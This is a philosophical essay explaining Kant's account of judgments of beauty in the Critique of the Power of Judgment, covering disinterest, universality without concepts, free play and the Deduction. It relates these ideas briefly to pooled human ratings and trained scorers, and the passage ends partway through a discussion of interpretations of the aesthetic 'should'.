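# Kant on Judgments of Beauty: Universal Agreement Without Concepts, and What It Means for Pooled Ratings and Trained Scorers

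## What Kant means by a judgment of beauty

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) published the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, the last of his three *Critiques*, in 1790. The *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) deals with knowledge and the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with morality. The third *Critique* covers beauty, art, the sublime, and the use of purposes in understanding nature. It opens with Kant's account of beauty, the *Analytic of the Beautiful*, which has twenty-two short sections. Paul Guyer and Eric Matthews translated it into English in 2000. Scholars cite the sections by number and by volume and page of the German Academy edition, so "§8, 5:216" means section 8, volume 5, page 216.

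Philosophers of Kant's time explained taste in two opposed ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* calls empiricist and rationalist. The empiricists David Hume, Francis Hutcheson and Edmund Burke held that a judgment of taste expresses a feeling and contains no knowledge of the object. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*, they also thought human nature definite enough that people's responses have a good deal in common beneath habit and custom. The chief rationalist was Alexander Baumgarten, who gave aesthetics its name in his 1735 master's thesis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *18th Century German Aesthetics* (2007). On the rationalist view, a person who finds a thing beautiful knows its perfection, but in a confused way, through the senses.

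Kant argued against the rationalists that to find a thing perfect of its kind, one must first know what sort of thing it ought to be. If someone comes upon a plot of grass ringed by trees in a forest and doesn't think of a purpose for it, such as country dancing, they have no idea of its perfection, only of its shape. Kant also objected that if beauty were perfection dimly grasped, "beautiful" and "good" would differ only in clarity. The difference would be like that between an ordinary person's conviction that deception is unjust and a philosopher's, which rests on the same principles but understands them more clearly (§15, 5:227–228). Kant agreed with the empiricists that taste rests on feeling. But a bare report of feeling gives nobody else a reason to agree, and Kant thought that people who call a thing beautiful expect agreement. He wanted an account that would keep both the feeling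 and the expectation.

### Feeling and disinterested pleasure

Kant calls a judgment "aesthetic" when it rests on the judging person's feeling of pleasure or displeasure (§1, 5:203–204). He distinguishes this feeling from sensation. A person perceives the green of a meadow in the meadow, but the pleasure they take in the green is a response to it and gives no information about the meadow (§3, 5:206). A determinate concept works as a rule for checking whether a thing falls under it. Anyone who has the concept *square*, for example, can measure a table top and show a doubter that it is square. Kant uses the term "judgment of taste" for the judgment that a particular thing is beautiful, made from one's own pleasure in it. Such a judgment applies no rule of this kind.

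For Kant, the only pleasure that counts in a judgment of beauty is the pleasure of merely looking at a thing or picturing it, however little one cares whether it exists. In §2 he imagines being asked whether he finds a palace beautiful. He might reply that he does not care for things made merely to be gaped at, or answer like the Iroquois chief who liked nothing in Paris better than the cook-shops. He might complain, as Rousseau did, that the great waste the sweat of the people on such luxuries, or say that on a desert island he would not even bother to wish for a palace if he already had a comfortable hut. Kant would grant all of these remarks, but none of them answers whether merely looking at the palace or picturing it pleases him (§2, 5:204–205).

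A pleasure that passes this test is disinterested, meaning that it does not depend on wanting the thing or on its usefulness. Kant defines "interest" obscurely, as a satisfaction that we combine with the representation of an object's existence (§2, 5:204). Rind (2010), in *The Concept of Interest and Kant's Distinction*, compares this wording with Kant's moral writings and concludes that an interest is an expectation: when we will something to exist, we expect satisfaction from its existence. Disinterest in this sense does not mean boredom, since Kant observes that we linger over beautiful things because the contemplation of them "strengthens and reproduces itself" (§12, 5:222). A disinterested pleasure can also make us want to own a painting, as long as the pleasure does not depend on that wish.

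Kant sometimes makes a stronger claim, as in a note to §2, where he says that a pure judgment of taste does not even give rise to an interest (5:205n). Rind distinguishes the two claims, calling a pleasure "disinterested" if no interest grounds it and "without any interest" if it also produces none. The weaker claim is more plausible, and Kant's later argument for universality uses only that one.

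### The agreeable, the beautiful and the good

Kant distinguishes beauty from two other sources of pleasure, the agreeable and the good. The agreeable pleases the senses of the person judging. The good is what a person approves by means of a concept, either as useful for something or as good in itself. Kant separates the three by asking whether the pleasure involves an interest, whether it needs a concept, and whether the person who feels it asks others to agree.

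| | The agreeable | The beautiful | The good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Wine, a spiced dish | A flower, a palace | A useful tool, a just act |
| Interest? | Yes: it arouses desire for more of the kind (§3, 5:207) | No (§2, 5:204–205) | Yes: to will a thing is to take an interest in it (§4, 5:209) |
| Concept? | No: it rests on sensation (§4, 5:207) | No determinate concept (§4, 5:207) | Yes: of what the thing should be (§4, 5:207) |
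| Agreement of others? | Not asked for (§7, 5:212) | Asked for, without proof (§§7–8, 5:212–216) | Asked for, through a concept (§7, 5:213) |

In ordinary talk, a diner can call a heavily spiced dish agreeable but admit that it is not good because of its consequences (§4, 5:208). For Kant, animals without reason can also find things agreeable, and any rational being can recognise the good, but only human beings, who have both senses and reason, can find things beautiful (§5, 5:210).

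The weakest entry in the table is the interest that Kant finds in the agreeable. His only argument for it is that finding a thing agreeable excites a desire for more things like it. Rind objects that a person who has had enough wine may find the last glass agreeable and want no more. Besides, a desire is not yet an act of will, and on Kant's own definition only willing involves an interest. If every agreeable thing became an object of the will, Kant's moral philosophy would collapse, because it holds that people can decline to act on their inclinations. Rind proposes to keep the contrast but drop the word "interest". Our senses determine what we find agreeable and practical reason determines what we find good, but neither determines what we find beautiful. Kant seems to have this in mind when he calls pleasure in the beautiful the only "free" satisfaction (§5, 5:210). This is a good solution,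 though it means that the absence of desire cannot by itself distinguish the pleasure of a poem from that of a glass of wine.

On the question of agreement, Kant appeals to how people speak. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable is perfectly content to be told that he should say it is "agreeable to me". The same goes for colours and sounds. One person finds violet gentle and another finds it dead, one loves wind instruments and another strings, and Kant thinks it would be folly to argue that either is wrong (§7, 5:212). But he finds it ridiculous for a man who prides himself on his taste to say that a building, a coat or a poem is "beautiful for me". If the thing pleases only him, he should not call it beautiful. When he uses that word, he judges for everyone and speaks as if beauty were a property of the thing, although Kant holds that it is not (§7, 5:212–213).

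The claim to everyone's agreement is separate from how often people in fact agree. Kant knows that tastes in food and entertainment often coincide, and he mentions the host who is good at pleasing all his guests. Such a host relies on empirical rules, which hold only for the most part, and not on a claim about everybody (§7, 5:213). Kant finds it strange that people often agree widely in matters of the senses without requiring agreement of one another, yet keep expecting agreement about beauty even though others often reject their verdicts. They quarrel over particular cases but never over whether such a claim is possible (§8, 5:214).

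### The four moments

Kant divides his analysis into four "moments", which he takes from the logic of his day: quality, quantity, relation and modality. Wenzel argues in *Disinterestedness and Its Role in Kant's Aesthetics* that "moment" is used here in its physical sense and means something like a force. Kant says he begins with quality because a judgment of beauty attends to it first (5:203n).

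Kant discusses the disinterested pleasure of the palace example under quality (§§1–5). He then turns to quantity (§§6–9), meaning how widely the judgment holds, and says that the beautiful "pleases universally without a concept" (5:219).

Relation (§§10–17) concerns purposes. A beautiful thing looks as though someone had designed it to suit our powers of perception and thought, yet we assign it no purpose when we find it beautiful. Kant contrasts a tulip with stone tools from ancient burial mounds. The tools have a hole, as if for a handle, and anyone who sees one assumes it was for something, even without knowing what. That assumption keeps the tool's shape from pleasing us as the tulip's does, since we think of no purpose when we look at the tulip (5:236n).

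Modality (§§18–22) concerns necessity. A person who calls something beautiful thinks that others should agree, and offers the judgment as an example of a rule that nobody can state (§18, 5:237). Kant says that this presupposes a common sense (*sensus communis*), a shared capacity to judge by feeling, which he distinguishes from everyday good sense (§20, 5:238). Kant's readers disagree about what kind of "should" this is.

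### From disinterest to universality

The rest of Kant's theory depends on the heading of quantity, which he opens in §6 with a short argument. A person takes pleasure in a thing and is aware that the pleasure isn't based on any interest. The pleasure therefore does not come from the person's own inclinations. Finding no "private conditions", or grounds specific to one individual, the person must suppose that everyone shares the grounds of the pleasure, and so must believe there is reason to expect a similar pleasure in everyone (5:211). Harbin (2020), in *Universality Without Normativity*, makes explicit that the conditions must be either private or present in everyone, so ruling out the private ones leaves only those that everyone shares.

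Kant adds that this universality cannot come from concepts, because no concept can make a person feel pleasure (he excepts moral laws, which carry an interest). That leaves subjective universality, a validity that the person claims for everyone who judges and that rests on shared feeling (§6, 5:211–212).

However, a pleasure might be free of interest and still be peculiar to one person. In *Kant and the Claims of Taste*, Guyer (1997) says that someone who judges a thing beautiful goes beyond the evidence of a private feeling and imputes the pleasure to everyone else. He denies that disinterest alone justifies this. Béatrice Longuenesse, another Kant scholar, agrees. Her example, which Palmer (2008) reports in *A Universality Not Based on Concepts*, is playing a game for its own sake with no wish to win. The player's pleasure comes from the mental activity and serves no further end, but it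 would be odd to expect everyone to share it. Henry Allison, who defends Kant's step from disinterest to universality, replied that Kant would find some interest even in this pleasure.

Allison may be right about games, but the objection does not depend on them. Suppose a quirk of eyesight or a forgotten childhood wallpaper makes a woman delight in a certain spacing of lines, though she wants nothing from the lines and has no use for them. If Kant replied that this cause is a private condition, and that her pleasure therefore fails his test, he would concede that private conditions include more than interests. The argument in §6 rules out only interests. Her failure to find a private condition does not help, since she may have one without knowing it. A pleasure might also be neither private nor universal, since the lecture notes in Bernstein Tapes' *Kant's Third Critique* raise the possibility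 of an attraction that a whole group shares and outsiders do not.

Fernández defends Kant in *The Analogical 'Ought' of Taste*, arguing that disinterest and universality are inseparable. Desires differ from person to person, so a pleasure based on them could never claim everyone's agreement, and an interest would fix in advance the mental activity that Kant needs to be free. Both points are sound, but they show only that universality requires disinterest. Fernández calls disinterest "indispensable", which does not answer the critics' complaint that it is not sufficient for universality. According to Palmer, Allison notes that the reverse inference does seem to hold: if a pleasure is universal and rests on no concept, it must be disinterested. Palmer herself leaves open whether the absence of private conditions is enough or whether people must also share a positive standard, and finds signs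 of both views in Kant.

§6 therefore fails as a proof. It works better as a description of how things look to the person judging, and Kant's phrasing allows this reading, since he writes of what such a person "must believe" (5:211). To justify the claim to agreement, he has to show that the pleasure has a source everyone has. He looks for it in the free play of imagination and understanding, a state in which the two fit each other without the person applying any particular concept. In the Deduction (§§30–39), he argues from this free play that everyone can be asked to agree.

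### One object, every judge

In §8 Kant distinguishes the universality of judgments of taste from that of ordinary universal statements, which range over objects. "All squares have four sides", for example, applies to everything that falls under the concept *square*. Kant counts every judgment of taste as singular because it concerns a single thing, such as the rose someone is looking at. The person must hold the object directly up to their own feeling, which responds to this rose, not to the concept *rose* (5:215). Kant adds that nobody lets others argue them into finding a garment, a house or a flower beautiful; people want to see it with their own eyes (5:215–216).

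The universality lies on the other side, among the people who judge. Kant says that the person extends the predicate "beautiful" over "the whole sphere of those who judge", although no concept of the object supports it (5:215). One can put the difference schematically:

- Logical universality: for every *x*, if *x* is a square, *x* has four sides.
- Subjective universality: for every person *y* who judges this rose, *y* should take pleasure in it.

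Logical universality implies subjective universality, but not the reverse. If something is true of all squares, it holds for everyone who thinks of a thing as a square. But even if this rose rightly pleases everyone, we can't infer anything about the next rose (5:215).

Kant calls the statement that roses in general are beautiful an aesthetically grounded logical judgment, a generalisation that someone draws from comparing many single judgments (5:215). It may well be true, but it no longer expresses pleasure in a rose that the speaker has in view. Rind observes that the same holds when someone calls a thing beautiful because other people have judged it so. Being about a single thing is not enough to make a judgment one of beauty either. "This rose is agreeable" is also about one rose and rests on feeling, and differs only in making no claim to everyone else's agreement.

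Kant thinks people can make this claim without being entitled to it. Someone who calls a thing beautiful believes they speak with a "universal voice", which Kant describes as only an idea (5:216). They can be sure that they mean the verdict as a judgment of taste, but they may remain uncertain whether it is one. The judgment is mistaken if a liking for something agreeable or useful has influenced it without their noticing.

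### Pooled ratings and trained scorers

In Kant's example, one person looks at one rose. Today it is common for many people, called raters, to look at many poems or pictures and either score each work or pick the better of two. Researchers pool these verdicts, often by averaging them, and train a model to predict the result. Such a model is a trained scorer, and it can score new works. It becomes a reward model when its scores are used to train another model, such as one that writes poems. The average combines many raters' responses to one work. The prediction extends their past responses to works none of them has seen, so it is closer to the generalisation about roses than to a verdict on the rose in view. Two practical questions remain, namely what an average of many people's verdicts establishes about beauty, and whether a model trained on such verdicts could state the grounds of its own.

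## Kant's argument that everyone can be asked to agree

Kant thinks a person who calls a thing beautiful can ask for everyone's agreement "without having to wait for the assent of others" (§36, 5:288), whereas averaging people's verdicts on a poem requires collecting them first. He justifies asking for agreement by tracing the pleasure in beauty to the free play of the powers we use to know things. Guyer (2006), in *The Harmony of the Faculties Revisited*, explains why Kant looks to these powers. Kant takes them to be common to all human beings, so a pleasure that arises from them could be common too. But ordinary knowledge consists in bringing things under concepts, so the pleasure in beauty must come from some other way the same powers can work together.

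### Free play

These powers are imagination and understanding. By "imagination" Kant means the capacity to combine what the senses take in, as well as to make things up. By "understanding" he means the capacity to think with concepts. When someone looks at a green square of cloth, their eyes take in patches of colour and edges at various angles. Imagination combines these into one thing by rules that the concepts *green* and *square* supply, and the person sees a green square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses this example, explains free play as the same activity without the particular rules. Imagination organises what the person sees in the way that concepts in general require, but no particular concept directs it. The person responds with a feeling of pleasure, which is not a perception of the thing as green or square.

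Kant's own descriptions, in the half of the book titled *Critique of the Aesthetic Power of Judgment*, are mostly metaphors. He says of imagination and understanding that "no determinate concept restricts them to a particular rule of cognition" (§9, 5:217), that the two enliven each other (5:219), and that imagination shows a "free lawfulness" (5:240). The last phrase sounds like a contradiction, and Kant admits that only understanding, not imagination, can give laws (5:241). He seems to mean that an object can happen to have just the form that imagination would compose in harmony with understanding if it were left free (5:240–241).

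Kant's most helpful example is a pepper garden in Sumatra. The traveller William Marsden reported that the island's wild beauty no longer attracted him much, but that he was charmed to find, in the middle of a forest, pepper plants trained on stakes in parallel rows. Kant replies that if Marsden had spent a day in the garden, it would have stopped entertaining him once he had taken in the pattern and begun to feel like a constraint, whereas the forest could have occupied him indefinitely (5:243). A regular pattern is easy to bring under a rule, so it leaves the imagination little to do.

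Kant does not describe what goes on in the mind of a person in this state. Kumar (2018), in *Kant and the Harmony of the Faculties*, reports Guyer's names for the three main readings of what happens. On the precognitive reading, a person goes through the steps of ordinary perception but stops before applying a concept, because the experience is already so strikingly unified. For example, someone might hear a phrase of birdsong as a shaped whole before thinking of it as a call or naming the bird. Dieter Henrich, Donald Crawford and the early Guyer read Kant this way. On the multicognitive reading, the person moves back and forth between several concepts without having to settle on any of them, as when a cloud looks like a ship and then like a sleeping dog. Kumar lists Fred Rush and Malcolm Budd among its supporters.

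On the metacognitive reading, which Guyer later adopted, the person does apply a concept, but the harmony goes beyond what the concept requires. Someone admiring a tulip knows that it is a tulip, but the curve of the petals has a unity that the concept *tulip* doesn't require, and a flower without that unity would still be a tulip. Guyer objects that the other two readings deny that we apply determinate concepts to beautiful things. He is surely right about the experience, since people who admire tulips usually know what they are looking at. His reading also fits Kant's text, provided that Kant denies only that concepts ground the pleasure, not that the person has them in mind.

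Kumar rejects all three and defends a "non-cognitive" alternative. On this account, seeing a tulip starts the process of recognising it, which produces an image suited to that task. This image prompts imagination to produce a freer one, and the pleasure comes when the person takes in the tulip in its freer form. The proposal keeps determinate concepts out, but Kumar acknowledges that Kant never mentions a second image.

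### Whether pleasure comes before judging

In §9 Kant asks whether a person first feels pleasure in an object and then judges it, or the other way round. He calls the answer "the key to the critique of taste" (5:216). Kant thinks that if the pleasure came first, it would be mere agreeableness and could hold only for that person, even if they claimed that everyone should share it (5:217). He concludes that the judging comes first and is the ground of the pleasure (5:218). But he has also said that a judgment of taste rests on pleasure, so the judgment and the pleasure seem to depend on each other.

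Guyer removes the circle by distinguishing two acts. Suppose a woman contemplates a vase, and the free play of her imagination and understanding gives her pleasure. She then reflects on where the pleasure came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guyer thinks that she cannot identify the source from the feeling itself. She has to work it out by elimination: if neither a sensation nor a satisfied desire produced the pleasure, free play must have done so, and she may expect others to share it. Only this second act is the judgment of taste. The account explains well how people can be wrong about beauty, since the woman may overlook a desire that contributed to her pleasure.

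One sentence of §9 is hard to fit into this account. Kant says that the pleasure is a consequence of the "universal capacity for the communication" of the person's state of mind (5:217). That puts the claim on other people before the pleasure, whereas Guyer puts it after. Guyer sets the sentence aside as a remnant of an earlier theory. Allison prefers to amend it so that the pleasure follows from a state of mind that everyone can share.

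Hannah Ginsborg accepts the sentence but rejects the two acts. On her reading, the woman performs a single act of judging, in which she takes her state of mind as she looks at the vase to be the one everyone should be in. Feeling the pleasure and making this judgment are the same thing, so neither has to come first. Allison finds a judgment that refers to itself in this way "inherently implausible", and objects that Ginsborg leaves no room for judging things ugly. Another difficulty is that the judgment has so little content. The woman claims that everyone should share her state of mind, but that state consists in making the claim, so it is hard to say what the vase contributes.

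Longuenesse proposes a compromise in which the woman feels two pleasures, one in the free play and another in her awareness that others can share it. This leaves Kant's sentence unchanged and gives her something definite to share, though few people looking at a vase would report feeling two pleasures. Guyer's account is the easiest to follow as a description of how people judge, while Ginsborg's is closer to the wording of §9.

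Kant also considers a simpler explanation, that human beings are sociable and enjoy being able to share their states of mind. He thinks this would be easy to establish from experience but would not be enough, because a person who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone to share the pleasure as something necessary (5:218). Kant still has to show that the person is entitled to expect this, whether the pleasure or the judging came first.

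### The argument of §38

Kant calls his proof a "deduction", his term for establishing a right to something. A person learns from experience that they take pleasure in a thing, and this needs no proof. According to §37, the proof must justify the claim they make in advance of experience, that the pleasure holds for everyone (5:289). Kant thinks this is easy to justify because beauty is not a concept of the object, so he doesn't have to prove that a concept applies to things, as he had to in the first *Critique* (5:290).

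The official argument takes up one paragraph and a footnote of *The Critique of Judgement*, as older translations call the book. Rind (2002), in *Can Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste Be Saved?*, reconstructs it in steps. With both assumptions from the footnote included, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a pure judgment of taste, the pleasure comes from merely judging the form of the object.
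2. This pleasure is therefore the feeling that the object suits our power of judgment.
3. People can communicate their thoughts and their knowledge, so the relation between imagination and understanding that knowledge requires must be the same in everyone (the footnote's first assumption).
4. The person judging has taken account of this relation alone, and no concept or sensation has decided the matter (the footnote's second assumption).
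5. The person may therefore expect the same pleasure of everyone.

Step 1 restates what Kant thinks he has established in the *Analytic of the Beautiful*. The word "form" is awkward here because Kant elsewhere uses it for shape and composition as opposed to colour (§14, 5:225), and few readers accept that colours cannot be beautiful. Rind argues that the Deduction does not depend on that sense of the word. The form that matters is the form of judging, meaning the use of imagination and understanding without a definite concept. Step 2 links the pleasure to the power of judgment. Without this link, facts about how people acquire knowledge would have no bearing on what they enjoy.

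Step 3 is the only premise about other people, so Kant's case for universality depends on it. He defends it by arguing that people whose powers worked differently could not communicate. This argument plausibly shows that people's powers are broadly similar. Two people who agree that the cloth is green and square must be able to sort what they see in much the same way, but they could still differ in many finer respects without misunderstanding each other.

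Step 4 limits the conclusion to pure judgments, and people often can't be sure that theirs are pure. Kant says that someone who gets this wrong misapplies the right to ask everyone to agree, but the right itself still stands (5:290n). He admits that such mistakes are easier to make in matters of taste than elsewhere, since the person is going by a feeling rather than a concept (5:290–291).

### The argument of §21

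Kant had already given a different version in §21, where he argues that we have good reason to assume a common sense, the shared capacity to judge by feeling:

1. We must be able to communicate our knowledge, for otherwise it would not correspond to objects and the sceptics would be right.
2. We must then also be able to communicate the state of mind that knowledge requires, which is a certain "proportion" between imagination and understanding.
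3. The powers have "a different proportion depending on the difference of the objects that are given" (5:238).
4. One proportion is "optimal for the animation of both powers of the mind" (5:239), and we can recognise it only by feeling.
5. We must be able to communicate this proportion too, and therefore also the feeling of it.
6. A feeling that everyone can share presupposes a common sense, so we may assume that there is one.

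Steps 1 and 2 serve the same purpose as the footnote to §38, but Kant now presents the premise as one that only a sceptic would reject. Step 3 is new, and seems to mean that recognising a tulip requires a different balance between the two powers than recognising a brick does. In step 4, Kant distinguishes some objects from the rest. He mentions neither beauty nor pleasure here, but the optimal proportion is evidently the one that beautiful things produce, and Rind takes the feeling of it to be the pleasure of taste. In step 5, Kant extends what holds of the other cases to this special one. In step 6, he arrives at the capacity that he said every judgment of taste presupposes.

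The conclusion is surprising because Kant derives a capacity for judging beauty from the needs of ordinary knowledge. Papp points out in *Matters of Taste* that the *Critique of Pure Reason* contains no hint that knowledge requires a common sense. Papp thinks the earlier book did not explain why different people should make the same objects out of their perceptions, and that Kant used his theory of taste to explain it. Papp conjectures that most of the theory's difficulties arise because Kant wanted it to explain both taste and knowledge. Papp says this is hard to prove, but the best-known objection to the Deduction does concern the step from knowledge to taste.

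### The "everything is beautiful" dilemma

Guyer and Ralf Meerbote independently formulated this objection around 1980. According to Rind, the French scholar Victor Basch had noticed part of it in 1896. Kant argues from the state of mind that all knowledge requires to the state of mind in which people enjoy beauty. If these are the same, nobody could recognise an ordinary object without taking the pleasure of taste in it. If free play instead requires something more than knowledge does, the fact that people share knowledge does not show that they will share the pleasure. Two people could agree on every fact about a vase, including its height, glaze and period, while only one of them enjoyed looking at it.

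The absurd consequence is that we would have to enjoy a thing in order to know what it is. The claim that everything is beautiful is not absurd in itself, and Rind lists philosophers from Heraclitus to R. G. Collingwood who have said something like it. Ugliness would also become hard to explain. If an ugly thing put imagination and understanding in discord, nobody could recognise it, because Kant holds that we need their harmony to recognise anything at all.

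Kant does distinguish the two states of mind in §40, where he says that imagination and understanding agree under the constraint of concepts when we know something, and agree freely when we find it beautiful (5:295–296). This avoids the absurdity but leaves him without a reason to think that everyone shares the free kind of agreement. Rind compares the mistake to an argument about headaches. Headaches are common, and migraine is a kind of headache, but it doesn't follow that migraine is common. Similarly, even if everyone has the general harmony that knowledge requires, it doesn't follow that everyone has the special harmony of free play when they look at the same vase.

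The readings of free play do not remove the difficulty. If free play is an early stage of perception, as the precognitive reading suggests, everyone has it, but with every object. If a person enjoys a unity beyond what the concept requires, as on the metacognitive reading, the pleasure can be limited to beautiful things, but nothing guarantees that other people will find the same extra unity. Some defenders look for a feature that knowledge and free play share. Manfred Baum suggests that both rest on an "inner purposiveness" in the relation of the two powers, which everyone must share. Rind replies that if this purposiveness always led to free play, every perception would please. If it does so only sometimes, it may do so in one person because of a quirk. Hud Hudson distinguishes degrees of attunement between the powers, some for knowledge and others for beauty and ugliness, but shared knowledge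 shows only that people share the degrees that knowledge requires.

### Replies to the dilemma

One response is to accept that everything can be beautiful. Theodore Gracyk argues that this was Kant's view, and Ginsborg and Angela Breitenbach have stressed a point in its favour: if beauty is not a property of objects, no feature of an object can rule out someone rightly finding it beautiful. Gracyk's claim is milder than the absurd one that we must enjoy whatever we understand, since a person who can enjoy a parking ticket can also read it without enjoying it. On his account, ugly things are those that please us less because they are hard to unify.

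But "can" is too weak for Kant, who says that others *should* share the pleasure. Rind also observes that nothing about shared knowledge settles how much harmony a given object should produce in everyone. Someone who finds one vase more beautiful than another could not then claim that others should agree. Raters who pick the better of two poems make this kind of comparison, so Gracyk's solution would leave their verdicts without the authority that Kant wanted to secure.

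Allison instead thinks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Kant wanted to prove only that claims to everyone's agreement can be legitimate in general, not that any particular claim is. On this reading, it is no objection that the Deduction doesn't establish the legitimacy of a given judgment about a given vase. This fits Kant's remark that mistakes in applying the right do not cancel it. Anthony Savile and Andrew Chignell reply that a general entitlement isn't enough, because people make judgments of taste about particular things.

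Allison has a fair answer to this, since a general right is worth having even if nobody can be sure when they are exercising it correctly. But the dilemma also affects the general claim. If free play requires something beyond what knowledge requires, and Kant has not shown that people share it, then for all he has proved there may be no object that everyone should enjoy. Allison's reading makes Kant's conclusion more modest, but it does not show that people share what free play requires.

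Ameriks argues that beauty is objective in the way colour is. A cloth's greenness depends on how it looks to people, yet the cloth really is green, and someone who sees it as grey has missed something. If beauty is like this, someone who calls a vase beautiful asks for agreement on the same basis as someone who calls the cloth green. Ginsborg objects that we can learn a thing's colour from other people, whereas Kant says that we want to submit a thing to our own eyes before we call it beautiful (§8, 5:216). Ameriks has answered her, and the dispute continues. Her point may show only that Kant restricts how people may arrive at the judgment, which would leave open what they are judging.

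A more serious weakness of the analogy is that it requires a standard of normal perception for beauty, and Ameriks does not show that Kant has one. Ameriks suggests that the special state of mind occurs whenever a person perceives the right sort of object in a normal way, and Rind asks what "normal" means. If normal perception includes noticing the beauty, the claim is only that people who notice the beauty will notice it, which is trivial. If it means any perception good enough for recognising the vase, then everyone who recognises the vase has to enjoy it. An optician can test for normal colour vision, for example by asking people to read a numeral in a plate of coloured dots, but nobody has an equivalent test for taste that does not already rely on verdicts about beauty.

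Rind thinks that §21 escapes the dilemma because of its premise that each object requires its own proportion between imagination and understanding. Suppose that the proportion required to recognise this tulip happens to be the optimal one. Then everybody who recognises the tulip has the optimal proportion. A brick requires a different proportion, so people can recognise bricks without the pleasure of taste. Since everyone who knows a given object must be in the same state, the conclusion follows without a step from a general kind of harmony to a special kind.

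But the earlier problem returns on a smaller scale. If everyone who recognises the tulip has the optimal proportion, and this proportion always gives pleasure, then everyone who recognises the tulip must enjoy it. Yet people walk past tulips every day without enjoying them. Kant also gives no reason to believe that each object requires its own proportion. Rind says that this thesis "comes out of thin air" and notes that Kant appears to contradict it in §39, where he says that taste and ordinary sound understanding require the same proportion (5:292–293). The premise is harder to believe than the conclusion it is meant to prove, that people are entitled to call things beautiful.

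Rind concludes that the Deduction fails as a proof but may succeed as an explanation. If we already accept that people have the right to make judgments of taste, Kant's theory of the mind would account for that right, and anyone who rejects the theory should offer a better one. Kant's wording gives this reading some support, because he begins §38 with a condition ("If it is granted") and puts the conclusion in the future tense. This is the most convincing use of the argument, but it assumes the right, so it offers no reason to reject the view that "beautiful" is only a grander way of saying "agreeable to me."

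### Aesthetic ideas and morality

Other defenders draw on parts of Kant's book outside the Deduction. In *The Problem of Particularity in Kant's Aesthetic Theory*, Chignell starts from Guyer's complaint that nothing in §38 connects the shared powers with particular objects. Even if everyone is capable of free play, different roses might produce it in different people. Savile and Chignell both try to make the connection through aesthetic ideas, which Kant introduces in his discussion of art. An aesthetic idea is something imagined that prompts more thought than any concept can capture (§49, 5:314).

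Savile holds that a successful work of art presents a theme that matters to reason and that no experience could fully illustrate, such as freedom or immortality. Exploring the theme through this particular work is valuable to us and therefore pleasant, so we can expect any suitably placed person to enjoy the work. Savile thus bases agreement about beauty on agreement about what is worth thinking about. This account faces two good objections. Chignell objects that the pleasure is no longer disinterested, since it depends on meeting a need. Savile also locates the beauty in what the work is about, while Kant locates it in how our mental powers respond.

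Chignell's own version leaves the theme in the background. He uses Kant's example of Jupiter's eagle with lightning in its claws (§49, 5:315). A painting of Jupiter may show long hair and a throne, and the eagle leads the viewer's imagination to other thoughts, perhaps of Zeus, omnipotence or things that deserve worship. This series of thoughts seems inexhaustible, and the pleasure comes from running through it. Viewers need not have the same thoughts, as long as the painting sets off some such series in each of them. This account gives a particular object a definite role in producing free play, which neither §21 nor §38 does.

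But this does not show that the object will do the same for everyone. The eagle suggests very little to someone who has never heard of Roman gods. Chignell grants that the same works do not seem to affect everyone in this way, and replies that Kant is describing what should happen in a well-functioning mind under proper circumstances. That reply brings back the question of what counts as normal. It's also unclear how far the account covers flowers and birdsong, which Kant treats as the clearest cases of beauty. Chignell thinks it can be extended to nature, but says this would take further argument.

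R. K. Elliott, Crawford, Salim Kemal and Savile all ultimately base the claim to agreement on morality. Kant himself connects taste and morality. He says that if the mere possibility of sharing a feeling carried an interest for us, we could explain why people expect agreement in taste "as a sort of duty", though he adds that we are not entitled to assume this (§40, 5:296). Morality would supply what the Deduction lacks, since Kant thinks moral demands bind every rational being.

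Yet a moral reason to care about beauty does not give people a reason to agree about a particular vase, since two people could both cultivate their taste out of duty and reach opposite verdicts. According to Chignell, Guyer thinks that among these defenders only Savile has faced this difficulty with any success. The moral defence also conflicts with Kant's plan for the book. He wanted judgments of taste to have their own principle, which belongs to the power of judgment and not to reason. Rind argues that a justification borrowed from elsewhere would not defend Kant's argument.

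### Free play as psychology

Guyer later argued more radically, in *The Psychology of Kant's Aesthetics* (2008), that Kant's theory belongs to empirical psychology as eighteenth-century writers on taste practised it, whatever Kant believed. He thinks Kant plausibly connected the experience of beauty with knowledge in general. But Kant also claims that free play causes our pleasure, and Guyer finds nothing in this causal claim that we could know in advance of experience.

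This reading has much in its favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many interpreters who do not share Guyer's conclusion still describe free play as if it were a psychological process, occurring at a certain time and having certain effects. If it is one, researchers can investigate whether it occurs when people enjoy beautiful things and how similar it is across people. They can then use observation to study the gap that the dilemma exposes between sharing knowledge and sharing pleasure.

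Kant would have refused this help from psychology. He says in §21 that we may assume a common sense "without appeal to psychological observations" (5:239). Psychologists can measure how often people respond alike and perhaps explain why, but Kant says in §18 that even complete unanimity in people's verdicts could not show that their agreement was necessary (5:237). If Guyer is right, a person who calls a vase beautiful can still predict that others would enjoy it under ideal conditions, but free play does not also entitle them to say that others should enjoy it.

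## What agreement is demanded, and why votes do not establish it

Kant distinguishes predicting agreement from demanding it. A person who calls a thing beautiful does not claim "that everyone will concur with our judgment but that everyone should agree with it" (§22, 5:239). The difference matters when people disagree. If half the people in a courtroom stay seated when the judge comes in, someone who said that everyone would stand was wrong, but someone who said only that everyone should stand may still be right.

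Kant's wording for the demand varies in the *Analytic of the Beautiful*. In §7, someone who calls a thing beautiful demands agreement, rebukes people who judge otherwise and denies that they have taste (5:212–213). In §8 the person only "ascribes" agreement to everyone (5:216), and in §19 the person "solicits" it. Kant adds there that the "should" is conditional, since the person could count on everyone's assent only if they were sure of having judged the case correctly (5:237). Interpreters read these passages very differently. One way to distinguish their accounts is to ask what the majority's verdict shows about a woman's judgment when she finds a poem beautiful and most of its readers do not.

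### Prediction, duty or norm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guyer takes the woman to be predicting that everyone would share her pleasure under ideal circumstances, and Savile and Chignell follow him. The majority does not directly refute this prediction, because real readers are rarely in ideal circumstances. Some are tired, some dislike the poet's politics, and some want to impress a teacher. But the more carefully and impartially they have read the poem, the more their boredom counts against her. This reading helps explain why people care how others respond. It risks circularity, though, because if she counted circumstances as ideal only when people in them enjoyed the poem, nothing could show her to be wrong.

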